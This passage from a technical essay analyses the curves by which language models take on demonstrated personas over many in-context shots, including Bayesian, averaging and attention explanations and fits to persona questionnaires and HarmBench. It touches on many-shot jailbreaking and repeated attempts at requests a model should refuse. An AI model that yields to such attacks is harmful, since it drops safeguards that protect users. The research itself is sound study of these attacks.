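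*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) compares the two kinds of learning directly. In its synthetic data, each document comes from one of D topics, and each topic is a set of probabilities for K words. A learner that knows all the topics needs about ln D of evidence to identify the right one, and its excess loss then falls exponentially. A learner facing a new topic has to estimate K − 1 free probabilities, and its excess loss after t words is (K − 1)/(2t), once t is much larger than K. The best rule for new topics adds one to each word's count before computing frequencies, which corresponds to the many-word version of a Beta(1, 1) prior.

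They trained one-layer transformers on such documents, with a 64-word vocabulary. When the training documents covered 32 topics, the network's loss followed the exponential curve on those topics, but on new ones the network did worse than uniform guessing. With 8,192 training topics, the loss followed the slow curve on both familiar and new topics. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar division in two-layer networks trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Networks trained on an intermediate number of sources first estimated the source from the prompt and then, with more training, switched to identifying it among the sources they had memorised.

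These experiments show that transformers can approximate either Bayesian learner, at least in toy settings. They also create a problem for the simplest persona account. If a language model learned its characters in training, it should identify them, and the NLL should fall exponentially. But Anil and colleagues reported straight lines on log-log plots, which look more like estimation.

A non-Bayesian learner can also produce an exponent of 1. *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* (Liu, Tang and Huang, 2026) analyses a learner that has no prior and picks the parameters that make the shots most probable. Its excess loss also falls as 1/n, with a coefficient of d/2 when the shots are as informative about the parameters as the new question is. A measured exponent near 1 would therefore suggest that the model estimates a fixed number of quantities, but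 it wouldn't show that the model uses Bayes' rule.

### Exponents below 1

The formula d/(2n) suggests how a slower curve can arise. If the number of parameters that matter grows as n^ν, with ν below 1, the excess loss falls as n^(ν−1). Bialek and colleagues derive such curves for sets of hypotheses so rich that more data always reveals further detail. In their model, the prior probability within a distance D of the truth shrinks extremely fast as D goes to zero, in proportion to exp(−B/D^μ) for constants B and μ. The accumulated information then grows as n^(μ/(μ+1)), so the excess loss falls as n^(−1/(μ+1)), or n^(−0.5) when μ = 1.

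Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, reaches exponents below 1 by a simpler route. His learner memorises the label of every item it has seen and makes an error only on new ones. Applied to a persona, the items could be topics such as lying, money or loyalty, with the learner needing to see the persona's view on each topic once. This is also what Bayes' rule prescribes if the views are fixed and the view on one topic says nothing about the others. If topic i comes up with probability θ_i, the chance that the next question is about an unseen topic is

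Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n.

With m equally common topics, the error after n shots is (1 − 1/m)^n, which falls exponentially. For 20 topics, it is 0.0014 after 128 shots. Real frequencies are often much less even. In a Zipf distribution, the i-th most common item has probability proportional to i^(−(1+z)), and Hutter shows that the error then falls roughly as n^(−z/(1+z)). For z = 1, it is about 0.886/√n, or 0.078 after 128 shots. Rare topics slow the fall, and the exponent z/(1+z) is below 1 for every positive z. If the labels are noisy, the learner must also estimate rates, which adds a term that falls as 1/n when the loss is measured by NLL.

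The Pitman–Yor process, a prior for data in which new types can always appear, makes the growing number of hypotheses explicit. It has a concentration λ and a discount δ between 0 and 1. *Non-parametric Power-law Data Clustering* (2013) gives its prediction rule. After n observations of c different types, the next one is of a new type with probability

(λ + cδ) / (λ + n).

If every shot belongs to the same type, c stays at 1 and this probability falls as 1/n, just as in the Beta model. The exponent is smaller only if new types keep appearing. Under the process, c grows roughly as n^δ, so the probability of a new type falls as n^(−(1−δ)). With δ = 0.5 and λ = 0, this probability is 0.056 after 100 observations and 0.028 after 400.

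Hutter disagrees, stating without a derivation that this process (also called the two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process) leads only to an exponent of 1. That seems to be wrong unless δ = 0. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2011), in *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws*, report that the process produces Zipf-like frequencies when δ is above zero. The frequencies fall as i^(−1/δ), and putting this into Hutter's formula again gives an exponent of 1 − δ.

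These models apply to a yes/no persona questionnaire only if new shots keep raising questions that earlier answers don't help predict. That is plausible for a broad political outlook, but less so for a narrow trait, where a few answers should determine most of the others.

### Exponents above 1

The steepest persona curves seem to have exponents above 1. Neither estimating a fixed set of parameters nor learning ever more detail can produce exponents that large, so these curves need a different explanation.

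For a Bayesian learner, the NLLs of successive answers add up to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. Suppose one persona with prior ρ is certain to give all the demonstrated answers. The probability of the sequence is then at least ρ, so the sum of the NLLs is at most ln(1/ρ), however many shots there are. A power law without a floor has a finite sum only if its exponent is above 1. An exponent of 1 or less that continued indefinitely would therefore mean that the learner gave zero prior to every persona that always matches the demonstrations.

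A learner can produce a power law with an exponent above 1 if such a persona has to compete with others that match almost as reliably. As an illustrative construction, give prior ρ to a persona that always matches, and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over speakers with every other rate. Speakers of the second kind give n matching answers with an average probability of 1/(n + 1), and those who remain plausible then miss the next one with probability 1/(n + 2). Combining the two groups by Bayes' rule gives

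p(mismatch) = (1 − ρ) / [(n + 2)(1 + ρn)].

With ρ = 0.1, this is 0.19 at two shots, 0.0375 at ten and 0.0005 at 128. The exponent is close to 1 while ρn is small and approaches 2 as ρn grows. If the competing speakers follow a Beta(a, b) distribution instead, the final exponent is 1 + b, so b = 0.7 gives an exponent of 1.7. Here b describes how quickly the prior thins out near perfect consistency. If no competing speaker is nearly consistent, the fall is exponential, as with two personas.

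This construction starts with a fairly high probability of matching answers. It can reproduce a model that initially rejects the persona only if we add a default character with most of the prior probability, which again makes a slow start hard to explain.

The sum can also be used to estimate the prior from a measured curve. Suppose the NLL is 4.6 with no shots and then follows a power law that passes through 1 at two shots and 0.001 at 128. The total over all shots is about 11.4, which implies a prior of roughly 1 in 90,000 for the fully consistent persona. This estimate is only meaningful if the model updates according to Bayes' rule and the power law continues beyond the measured range.

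| What the learner is uncertain about | Fall in NLL towards its floor | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Which of a fixed list of personas is speaking | exponential | none |
| One rate of matching answers, with a Beta prior | b/n | 1 |
| d parameters, with some randomness in the answers | d/(2n) | 1 |
| Views on topics with Zipf frequencies | n^(−z/(1+z)) | below 1 |
| New types, under a Pitman–Yor process | n^(−(1−δ)) | below 1 |
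| Whether a speaker is fully or only nearly consistent | n^(−(1+b)) | above 1 |

For each exponent that the measured persona curves appear to have, some Bayesian learner can match it, so an exponent alone is weak evidence that a model is Bayesian. It is better evidence about which Bayesian explanation could be right. The simplest explanation, in which the model decides between a default character and one demonstrated persona, does not predict a power law.

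## How averaging and attention can produce the same power law

When a learner chooses between two fixed personas, its NLL falls exponentially, yet the published curves look like power laws. The two-persona explanation could still be right, because each published curve is an average over many prompts, and an average of exponentials can be a power law. A simple attention mechanism that never compares personas can also produce a power law. The worked examples again use invented numbers.

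### Averaging exponential curves

Suppose the NLL on each prompt starts at C and falls exponentially at its own rate μ, so that after n shots it is C e^(−μn). Suppose also that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. With shape α and rate parameter n_c, its density is

n_c^α μ^(α−1) e^(−n_c μ) / Γ(α),

where the gamma function Γ(α) makes the total probability equal to 1. The average NLL over all prompts is then

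C n_c^α / Γ(α) × ∫ μ^(α−1) e^(−(n_c + n)μ) dμ.

The integral is the one that normalises a gamma density, with n_c + n in place of n_c, so it equals Γ(α)/(n_c + n)^α. Substituting this gives

C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α),

which is exactly the bounded power law with K = 0. Anil and colleagues introduced that law without a theoretical reason, and averaging supplies one.

*Power laws of learning and forgetting*, which derives the same formula for human learners, shows that no other distribution of rates gives this curve at every n. With some other distributions, the average still approaches a power law as n grows. For example, if the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, it approaches a power law with an exponent of 1. But if the slowest rate is above zero, the average eventually falls exponentially.

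The table uses α = 1, n_c = 10 and C = 1, which gives a mean rate of 0.1 per shot.

| Shots (n) | NLL of a prompt with rate 0.1 | NLL of a prompt with rate 0.01 | Average NLL | Share of the average from the slowest tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 19% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.37 | 0.091 | 69% |
| 128 | 0.0000028 | 0.28 | 0.072 | 77% |

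By 128 shots, the fast prompts contribute almost nothing to the average, so it falls only as quickly as the slow prompts do. The average is therefore almost no guide to how a typical prompt behaves.

In the gamma model, the exponent α measures how similar the rates are across prompts, because their standard deviation divided by their mean is 1/√α. Anil and colleagues instead read the exponent as the speed of in-context learning. An exponent of 0.7 means that the standard deviation is 120 per cent of the mean, and an exponent of 1.7 means that it is 77 per cent. If a model learned twice as fast on every prompt, n_c would halve and α would stay the same. On log-log axes, the straight part of the curve would keep its slope but move down, by a factor of 3.2 if α is 1.7. Larger models could therefore have larger exponents because their rates vary less across prompts, and a lower intercept could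 reflect faster learning instead of a higher prior.

### What would have to differ between prompts

The averaging explanation requires differences in rate that last through the whole prompt, and choosing shots at random does not produce them. Suppose half the possible shots multiply the default character's odds by 0.9 and the other half by 0.1. Because the shots are independent, the average of the product over random prompts is the product of the averages, so the average odds fall exponentially, as 0.5^n. The share of more informative shots varies from prompt to prompt, but it varies less as the prompts get longer.

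If there are only two personas, varying the final question doesn't produce different rates of fall either. The posterior depends on the shots, not on the question that follows, so changing the question changes the height of the curve but not how fast it falls.

Rates can differ if a shot's relevance depends on the question. Answers about lying may help a lot in predicting the next answer about lying, but little in predicting one about money. Similarly, *Power laws of learning and forgetting* argues that a single student's average can follow a power law if some items are harder to learn than others. Each curve in such an average could still come from Bayesian updating, but the model would need a richer set of hypotheses than two fixed characters.

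### Repeated attempts at the same problem

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this averaging effect in data from language models, but they varied the number of attempts rather than shots. A model makes k independent attempts at a problem and succeeds if at least one attempt is correct. It never sees its earlier attempts, so it can't learn from them. Earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in k.

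If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this for the Pythia family of models on each of 128 mathematics problems. The average failure rate across problems follows a power law because p is very close to zero on some of them. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the exponent is b if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), and the exponent is 1.

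The theory also explains an exception. On 159 requests that a model should refuse, the success rate of repeated attempts followed a power law for most models, but improved faster than any power law for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Every request succeeded on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average improvement.

The exponential curve on each problem follows from the independence of repeated attempts alone. Using the same curve for shots requires an assumption about how the model uses evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore show that averaging produces power laws in real model data, but not that it produced the ones in Anil and colleagues' plots.

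### The power law of practice

Psychologists have argued over the same problem for decades (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018, *Refining the Law of Practice*). In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on how people get faster with practice, at tasks from simple movements to problem solving. They averaged the response times over participants, and a power function fitted better than an exponential in all 15. The result became known as the power law of practice, and psychologists took it as a fact to explain in several theories of skill.

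In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves to each participant and condition separately in 17 data sets, and an exponential fitted better than a power function in most cases. The averages had been misleading because everyone contributes to the early gains but only slow learners contribute to the late ones. In simulations reported in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, every artificial learner followed an exact exponential over 20 rounds of practice, yet a power function fitted the average better once there were more than a few learners.

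Evans and colleagues then checked whether the exponential had won only because it was the more flexible formula. They used a method of comparison that allows for flexibility, and they added versions of both formulas with a slow start. A delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the types of task. In it, the part of the response time that practice can remove shrinks in proportion to

(τ + 1) / (τ + e^(rn)),

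where n is the number of practice trials, r the learning rate and τ the size of the delay.

This is the two-persona curve in different symbols. If the prior odds against the demonstrated persona are τ to 1 and each shot adds r to its log-odds, the same expression gives the default character's probability divided by its starting value. The earlier example, with odds of 1 to 1,000 that double with each shot, has τ = 1,000 and r = ln 2. But someone getting faster at mental arithmetic is not inferring which of two characters is speaking, so even if single-prompt curves had exactly this shape, that alone would not show that the model was inferring a persona.

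### Anil and colleagues' attention model

Averaging over prompts is not the only alternative explanation. In a transformer, an attention head combines vectors from earlier positions in the text into a weighted average, with weights that sum to 1. Anil and colleagues show that one such head could produce a power law by itself. Their toy model has three stages:

1. The early layers gather the information in each shot at its last token. Call the vector that the head reads there v_i.
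2. The head gives all n shots equal weight and outputs their average, h_n = (v_1 + … + v_n)/n.
3. The later layers compute the probability of the demonstrated answer from the final question x and the average alone, as f(x + h_n).

With randomly chosen shots, h_n approaches the mean vector v, and the typical distance between them shrinks as 1/√n. A Taylor expansion approximates f near x + v by a constant, a term proportional to the deviation h_n − v, and a term proportional to its square. Averaged over many prompts, the linear term disappears because positive and negative deviations cancel. The squared term does not, and its average shrinks as 1/n. The average probability is therefore

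f(x + v) + c/n,

plus smaller terms, where c depends on how much the shot vectors vary and how f curves. If the typical deviation is 0.5 at four shots, it is 0.1 at a hundred, and its square falls from 0.25 to 0.01. The NLL approaches its floor with the same exponent of 1, provided that the limiting probability is above zero. However, nothing in the model guarantees that the NLL falls as shots are added, because the sign of c depends on f.

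Evidence accumulates under Bayes' rule but not in this model, because the head's average contains no count of the shots. If the shots were identical, a hundred would produce the same output as one, and the curve would be flat.

Arora and colleagues object to the toy model on different grounds. Real curves tend to level off at small n, and they argue that the model can't capture the true mechanism because it predicts a plain power law, which does not. This is not decisive. The Taylor expansion is accurate only when n is large, so the 1/n formula is not a prediction about the first few shots. Anil and colleagues also describe a variant that can level off. In this variant, the head gives some weight to the marker that opens every prompt. The marker's share of the attention is

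s/(n + s) = (1 + n/s)^(−1),

where s is the weight of the marker relative to a single shot. This is a bounded power law with an exponent of 1 and n_c = s. The flat part is long enough to see only if the marker gets several times as much weight as a shot, whereas Anil and colleagues discuss a marker with a lower attention score than the shots.

A bigger problem is that both versions of the toy model give an exponent of 1, whereas the measured exponents vary between language models. Anil and colleagues left testing the mechanism to future work.

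The variant with the marker is also less of a rival to Bayes' rule than it seems. Suppose v_i is 1 for a matching answer and 0 for any other, and the marker contributes a/(a + b) with relative weight s = a + b. The head's output is then

(a + number of matching shots) / (a + b + n),

which is the prediction of a Bayesian with a Beta(a, b) prior over the speaker's rate of matching answers. Anil and colleagues do not make this connection. An attention head that averages could therefore be the means by which a model carries out a Bayesian estimate, and finding such a head would not by itself count against the Bayesian explanation.

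### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that data can rarely establish a power law. At most, the data are consistent with one, and some alternatives may be ruled out. They study the distributions of quantities such as city sizes, so their tests don't apply directly to learning curves, but their warning does. They generated 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and fitting a straight line to the histogram on log-log axes gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5. They also tested 24 real data sets that other researchers had linked to power laws, and could rule out a power law for some of them. Stumpf and Porter, in *Critical Truths About Power Laws*, state that most reported power laws lack statistical support.

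The range of n makes the problem worse for persona curves. From 2 to 128 shots is a factor of 64, less than two orders of magnitude. Imagine a questionnaire on which every statement starts with an NLL of 1.5 and falls exponentially at one of four rates:

| Share of statements | Rate per shot |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 |
| 16% | 0.15 |
| 3.2% | 0.03 |
| 0.8% | 0.0045 |

The average NLL stays within 3 per cent of 1/n at every n from 2 to 128. On a log-log plot it would look like a straight line with a slope of −1, even though every term in the average is an exponential. At 128 shots, 87 per cent of the average comes from the slowest 0.8 per cent of statements, or eight in a questionnaire of 1,000. The difference becomes obvious only with much longer prompts. At 1,000 shots the average would be 0.00013, while the power law gives 0.001.

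A short range of n is a problem because each exponential can approximate the power law over roughly a fivefold range. Three or four groups of statements can therefore cover a factor of 64, and each further factor of five requires another group with a slower exponential. Dropping the early shots, where the line is not yet straight, shortens the range further and adds another adjustable choice to the fit.

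Comparing how well formulas fit existing data hasn't settled the question either. Arora and colleagues fitted four laws to curves from seven open models. The laws' average errors were between 16.0 and 16.8 per cent of the mean probability, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant.

### Curves for single prompts

Measurements on single prompts could distinguish between these explanations far better than another average could. An experimenter would keep the final question and the order of the shots fixed, add the shots one at a time, and record the NLL after each.

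| Explanation | NLL on a single prompt | Average over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential learning at different rates | falls exponentially | power law whose exponent depends on the slow prompts |
| One attention head that averages the shots | fluctuates around its limit by about 1/√n | power law with an exponent of 1 |
| Bayesian estimate of one rate, with every shot matching | falls smoothly as b/n | power law with an exponent of 1 |

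An average can follow a power law because each individual case does. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) analyses a predictor that sees tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Averaged over many coins, its excess loss after n tosses falls as 1/n, and transformers trained on such tosses show the same power law. By the general result for one unknown parameter, a Bayesian's expected excess loss on any single coin with a bias strictly between 0 and 1 also falls as 1/n, so the power law comes from the learner's uncertainty about each coin rather than from mixing fast and slow cases.

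Single-prompt curves would be noisy, but experimenters could combine them without creating a false power law by taking the logarithm of each prompt's NLL before averaging. If each NLL is C e^(−μn), its logarithm is a straight line in n, and so is the average of the logarithms. In the gamma example above, this gives a geometric mean NLL of 0.0000028 at 128 shots, compared with 0.072 for the ordinary average. If every prompt follows the same power law, the two methods give the same result. Averaging logarithms works as a test only while the NLL is well above any floor.

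No one seems to have published curves for single prompts as the number of shots grows. The closest are Schaeffer and colleagues' curves for single problems, which track the number of attempts instead. However, Arora and colleagues recorded the probability of the answer at every shot in 50 prompts for each model and dataset. The question changes from shot to shot in those prompts, which adds noise, but averaging the logarithms at each n would still give a first test.

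## A scaling law derived from Bayes' rule and its fit to toy and real models

Arora and colleagues started from Bayes' rule rather than asking what could produce a power law. They derived the curve for a learner that chooses among a fixed list of tasks, then fitted it to data alongside the power laws. Their formula fits about as well as its rivals overall, and no better on persona questionnaires. The fitted value of one parameter, the in-context learning (ICL) efficiency coefficient κ, is also far from what Bayes' rule seems to require. Some of the worked examples below use invented numbers.

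### Deriving the law

The learner has M possible tasks, T₁ to T_M. Task m has a prior ρ_m and gives a probability to every possible example. In the persona setting, a task is a persona and an example is a shot. After shots x₁ to xₙ, the posterior weight of a task is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives to all those shots. The learner predicts the next shot, x, by averaging over the tasks with these weights:

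p(x | x₁ … xₙ) = Σ ρ_m p(x₁|T_m) … p(xₙ|T_m) p(x|T_m) / Σ ρ_m p(x₁|T_m) … p(xₙ|T_m).

Arora and colleagues then assume that all the shots, including the next one, are identical. If task m gives such a shot probability P_m, the product of n likelihoods becomes P_m^n, and the result is the formula given earlier for a fixed list of personas. Without this assumption, the curve would be the average of a ratio over many possible prompts, which differs from the ratio of the averages and has no comparably simple form.

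The assumption can exaggerate the evidence. In the earlier example, with match rates of 90 per cent for the narcissist and 30 per cent for the default character, each matching shot adds 1.10 to the log-odds. But a real narcissist's shots would include some mismatches, each of which subtracts 1.95, so the average gain per shot is 0.79. Persona questionnaires largely avoid this problem because every shot gives the persona's answer, although some statements are still stronger evidence than others.

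For a single demonstrated task, the law that Arora and colleagues fit has two terms:

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(κn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(κn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(κn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(κn)].

P⁺ is the probability of the demonstrated task's examples under that task, and P⁻ is their probability under the alternative. ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the two priors. The coefficient κ multiplies the number of shots, so 20 shots with κ = 0.5 count as 10. Arora and colleagues include it because a model processes text token by token rather than example by example, and some examples are more informative than others.

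Fitting several tasks together requires the probability that each task assigns to examples from every task, including its own. With five tasks, that means 25 probabilities, five priors and κ. Only five of the probabilities, the ceilings that the curves approach, are directly visible in the data. In their main version, Arora and colleagues therefore reduce the total from 31 parameters to 16 by giving each task one probability for its own examples and one for examples from any other task.

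### The rival formulas and the measure of error

The rivals are the power law, the bounded power law and a log-logistic law,

NLL = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K.

This is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of n. Arora and colleagues noticed that the bounded law levels off at both ends, as a logistic curve does, so they tried a logistic curve. The two formulas differ only in whether the 1 is inside or outside the power, which changes the shape. With C = 1, K = 0, n_c = 10 and α = 2, the log-logistic NLL is still 0.96 at two shots, compared with 0.69 for the bounded law. At 100 shots the two are close, at 0.0099 and 0.0083.

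Arora and colleagues score each fit by its normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE). They take the square root of the mean squared difference between fitted and measured probabilities, then divide it by the mean measured probability. For example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.02 and the mean probability is 0.8, the NRMSE is 0.025. They compare laws with paired t-tests and count a difference as significant when p is below 0.05.

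The ranking of such similar formulas can depend on the fitting procedure. Arora and colleagues' first optimiser gave noisy results and obviously poor scores for some laws, particularly the log-logistic. After they switched to another method, the log-logistic scored best. They also required P⁻ to be below P⁺ in the tied versions of the Bayesian law, which made the fits slightly worse but easier to interpret.

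### Small models with a known prior

Arora and colleagues first tested the law where they knew the true prior. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on synthetic text designed by Xie and colleagues, with documents from five equally common hidden Markov models. The transformers had one to 16 layers and up to 114 million parameters, and all were trained with about the same amount of compute. Each prompt was a series of short sequences from one of the five hidden Markov models, and the score was the probability the transformer gave to the correct last token in each sequence. Transformers with one or two layers were excluded from the averages because they did not learn from the examples.

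| Law | Parameters for five tasks | NRMSE, whole curve | NRMSE, forecast from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Log-logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian, main version | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Bayesian, tied differently | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0603 |
| Bayesian, untied | 31 | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |

The laws fit the whole curve almost equally well. Their forecasts, shown in the last column, differ much more in accuracy, and the main Bayesian version did best. It also did best when Arora and colleagues instead trained all the networks for the same number of steps, with an error of 0.0472 against 0.0734 for the power law.

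However, the same Bayesian formula without tying gave the worst forecasts, so Bayes' rule alone can't explain the main version's success. The number of free parameters probably matters a lot. If the examples filled these networks' 1,024-token context, the first 5 per cent would be about 13 examples of length three, or only five of length ten. Five curves with five points each supply 25 measurements, fewer than the untied version's 31 parameters.

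Forecasting an S-shaped curve from its beginning is difficult. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that three exact values determine a logistic curve, but only if the underlying process is logistic. The Bayesian law can be hard to extrapolate from the first few shots even when it is exactly right. Suppose each shot doubles the demonstrated task's odds and the alternative almost never gives the demonstrated answer. A prior of 0.1 per cent with a ceiling of 98 per cent, and a prior of 0.2 per cent with a ceiling of 49 per cent, both give a probability of about 3 per cent after five shots. After 20 shots, the probabilities are 98 and 49 per cent. Sharing the priors and κ across five curves limits the combinations that can fit the data, which may be why the tied versions did well.

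The advantage also didn't last as more data became available. With the first 10 per cent of the points, the power law had a slightly lower average error, 0.0415 against 0.0439. In an earlier version of the paper, the Bayesian law was still ahead at 10 per cent, by 0.041 to 0.056, but with half the points both laws had an error of about 0.030. (These averages are calculated from the published errors for individual networks.)

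Each of the four laws can only rise or only fall as n grows, so none can reproduce a curve that changes direction. In some of Xie and colleagues' synthetic settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered with more. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar structure of the prompt interferes with the network's predictions at first.

### The fitted prior and efficiency on synthetic text

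The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, as they should be, and came closer to uniform with longer examples. This supports reading ρ as a prior, but it is a rather easy test, because five similar curves will tend to produce five similar fitted priors whatever those parameters mean. A harder test would be to train on sources with unequal frequencies and check whether the fit recovers them.

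Arora and colleagues also found that κ tended to rise with the length of the examples, which Xie and colleagues' theory explains. In that theory, the evidence from one example is the sum of a term for each of its k tokens, minus an error that comes from the joins between examples and does not grow with k. Longer examples therefore carry more evidence. But the experiment scores only the last token, so P⁺ and P⁻ describe only that token, and κ has to account for the evidence in the others. An exact Bayesian could therefore have a κ above 1 on this text without counting any evidence twice.

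*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a stricter test, using small GPT-2-style transformers trained on synthetic tasks whose exact Bayesian predictions can be calculated. Over 1,000 test prompts for each number of examples, a well-trained transformer's squared error closely tracked that of the exact Bayesian predictor. After a few examples, the transformer's error also approached that of a predictor that knew the family of tasks in advance. The benchmark has no priors or coefficients to adjust, so it is harder to match by accident than a fitted curve. One could run the same comparison on Xie and colleagues' text, because the five sources are known.

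### Seven instruction-tuned models

Nobody can calculate the exact Bayesian prediction for language models trained on natural text, so Arora and colleagues again had to rely on fitted curves. They tested the seven Gemma and Llama models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters, on the three persona questionnaires, the reasoning datasets CREAK and LogiQA, and HarmBench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. They filled the prompt with shots but used only the first 90 per cent of them, because many models got worse near the end.

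The first column of errors below is the average Arora and colleagues calculated. The other two columns are averages calculated for this comparison from the errors they published.

| Law | All datasets | Three persona questionnaires | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0.1599 | 0.050 | 0.622 |
| Bayesian, main version | 0.1628 | 0.054 | 0.622 |
| Bounded power | 0.1637 | 0.050 | 0.645 |
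| Power | 0.1675 | 0.054 | 0.656 |

The differences in the overall average are mostly insignificant, and they mainly reflect how well each law fits HarmBench. This dataset, one of six, accounts for about 64 per cent of the Bayesian law's total error. Its errors are large partly because NRMSE divides by the mean probability, which is small when a model rarely gives the demonstrated answer. The Bayesian law has a lower average error than the bounded law only because of one curve, Gemma 7B on HarmBench. Without that curve, the averages would be 0.156 for the Bayesian law and 0.153 for the bounded law.

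On the personas alone, the Bayesian law has the highest average error of the four, slightly above that of the plain power law. It fits better than the plain power law on nine of the twelve Llama curves but on only one of the nine Gemma curves. It has a clearly lower error than the bounded law on almost none of the curves. These differences are a fraction of a percentage point for the Llama models and up to about 1.5 points for the Gemma models, so they don't refute the Bayesian law, but they give no reason to prefer it either.

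The choice of tying scheme matters as much as the choice between theories. On the nine Gemma persona curves, the main version of the Bayesian model had a calculated average error of 0.095. A version with the same number of parameters but a different tying scheme had an average error of 0.085, lower than any rival.

The success of the log-logistic law is hard to interpret because similar curves fit data unrelated to personas. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks AI agents as they improve at tasks over 12 hours. Their average progress over 134 tasks closely follows a log-sigmoid, a curve much like the log-logistic law. Individual tasks have noisy, irregular curves, but the fit improves steadily as the average includes more tasks.

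Arora and colleagues write that their results strengthen the claim that language models perform Bayesian inference but do not necessarily prove it. They also say that exact Bayesian reasoning over everything in a web-scale training set may be beyond current models, but that these models could still behave in an approximately Bayesian way.

### Which part of the curve determines which parameter

Arora and colleagues see the main advantage of their law in its parameters, which are supposed to mean something, unlike the C and α of a power law. Their account of fine-tuning rests on reading the fitted prior and probabilities literally. It therefore matters whether a curve can determine them. Rearranging the two-term law gives

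p(n) = P⁻ + (P⁺ − P⁻) / (1 + (ρ⁻/ρ⁺) e^(−sn)), with s = κ ln(P⁺/P⁻).

This is an ordinary logistic curve in n, with four features:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability at the start (n = 0) | ρ⁺P⁺ + ρ⁻P⁻ |
| Ceiling | P⁺ |
| Steepness, in log-odds per shot | s = κ ln(P⁺/P⁻) |
| Midpoint, or crossover point N* | ln(ρ⁻/ρ⁺) / s |

Since the two priors add up to 1, there are also four unknowns, and a complete, noise-free curve would determine them all. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023) calls this structural identifiability and distinguishes it from practical identifiability, which concerns what a limited set of noisy measurements can determine. To test practical identifiability, one fixes a parameter at a series of values and refits all the others each time. If the fit stays almost equally good over a wide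 range of values, the data do not determine that parameter.

The prior and P⁻ are hard to estimate separately when the curve begins well above zero, because the persona could already have a high prior or the default character could often give the same answer. The table compares two fits with P⁺ = 1.

| | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of the persona | 80% | 67% |
| P⁻ | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| κ | 0.022 | 0.122 |
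| Probability of a match, 0 shots | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 shots | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| 20 shots | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| 30 shots | 98.8% | 99.0% |

The two curves never differ by more than about a quarter of a percentage point, so few experiments could tell the fits apart. Yet in fit A the default character almost never gives the demonstrated answer, while in fit B it does so 40 per cent of the time and κ is more than five times as large.

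The prior and P⁻ are easier to separate for personas that a model initially rejects. If the ceiling is near 100 per cent, neither can be much higher than the starting probability. The length of the flat start helps to separate them, because the prior log-odds equal minus the steepness times the midpoint. For the earlier curve, which gains 0.69 in log-odds per shot and reaches its midpoint at ten shots, this formula gives the correct prior of 0.1 per cent.

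Even then, the estimate of κ is less secure, because κ depends on the logarithm of P⁻, while the height of the curve depends on P⁻ itself. Suppose the ceiling is 98 per cent and the steepness is 0.2. Lowering P⁻ from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent reduces κ from 0.051 to 0.024. With a low prior, the same change lowers the start of the curve by only about two percentage points.

Averaging over prompts introduces a different kind of error, because it flattens the S-shaped curve when some prompts cross over earlier than others. If the curve with a prior of 0.1 per cent has a crossover at ten shots on average, with a standard deviation of five shots between prompts, the averaged curve is less than half as steep as the individual curves. Fitting it would give a prior of about 4 per cent and a κ less than half its true value. More data would not remove this bias, because the averaging causes it.

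### What a κ other than 1 means

Bayes' rule counts each shot once, at the full strength of its likelihood, which corresponds to a κ of 1. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the fitted κ was only 0.067 on Machiavellianism, 0.064 on psychopathy and 0.026 on narcissism. Taken literally, these values mean that the model needs between 15 and 39 shots to gain the evidence that one shot should provide. The explanation for a κ above 1 on synthetic text doesn't apply here, because the scored answer on these questionnaires should also carry most of the evidence about the persona.

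A small κ makes the learner's updates inconsistent with its predictions. In the earlier example, the default character matches 2 per cent of the time and the persona always does, so one shot should multiply the persona's odds by 50. With κ = 0.064, it multiplies them by only 1.28. That would be the right update if the default character matched 78 per cent of the time, but the learner uses the 2 per cent figure when it makes predictions.

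A small κ lets the law fit a slow change. With κ = 1, a crossover at ten shots requires prior odds of about 1 to 10^17. With κ = 0.064, odds of 1 to 12 are enough, though a prior that high also raises the initial probability of a matching answer to about 9 per cent.

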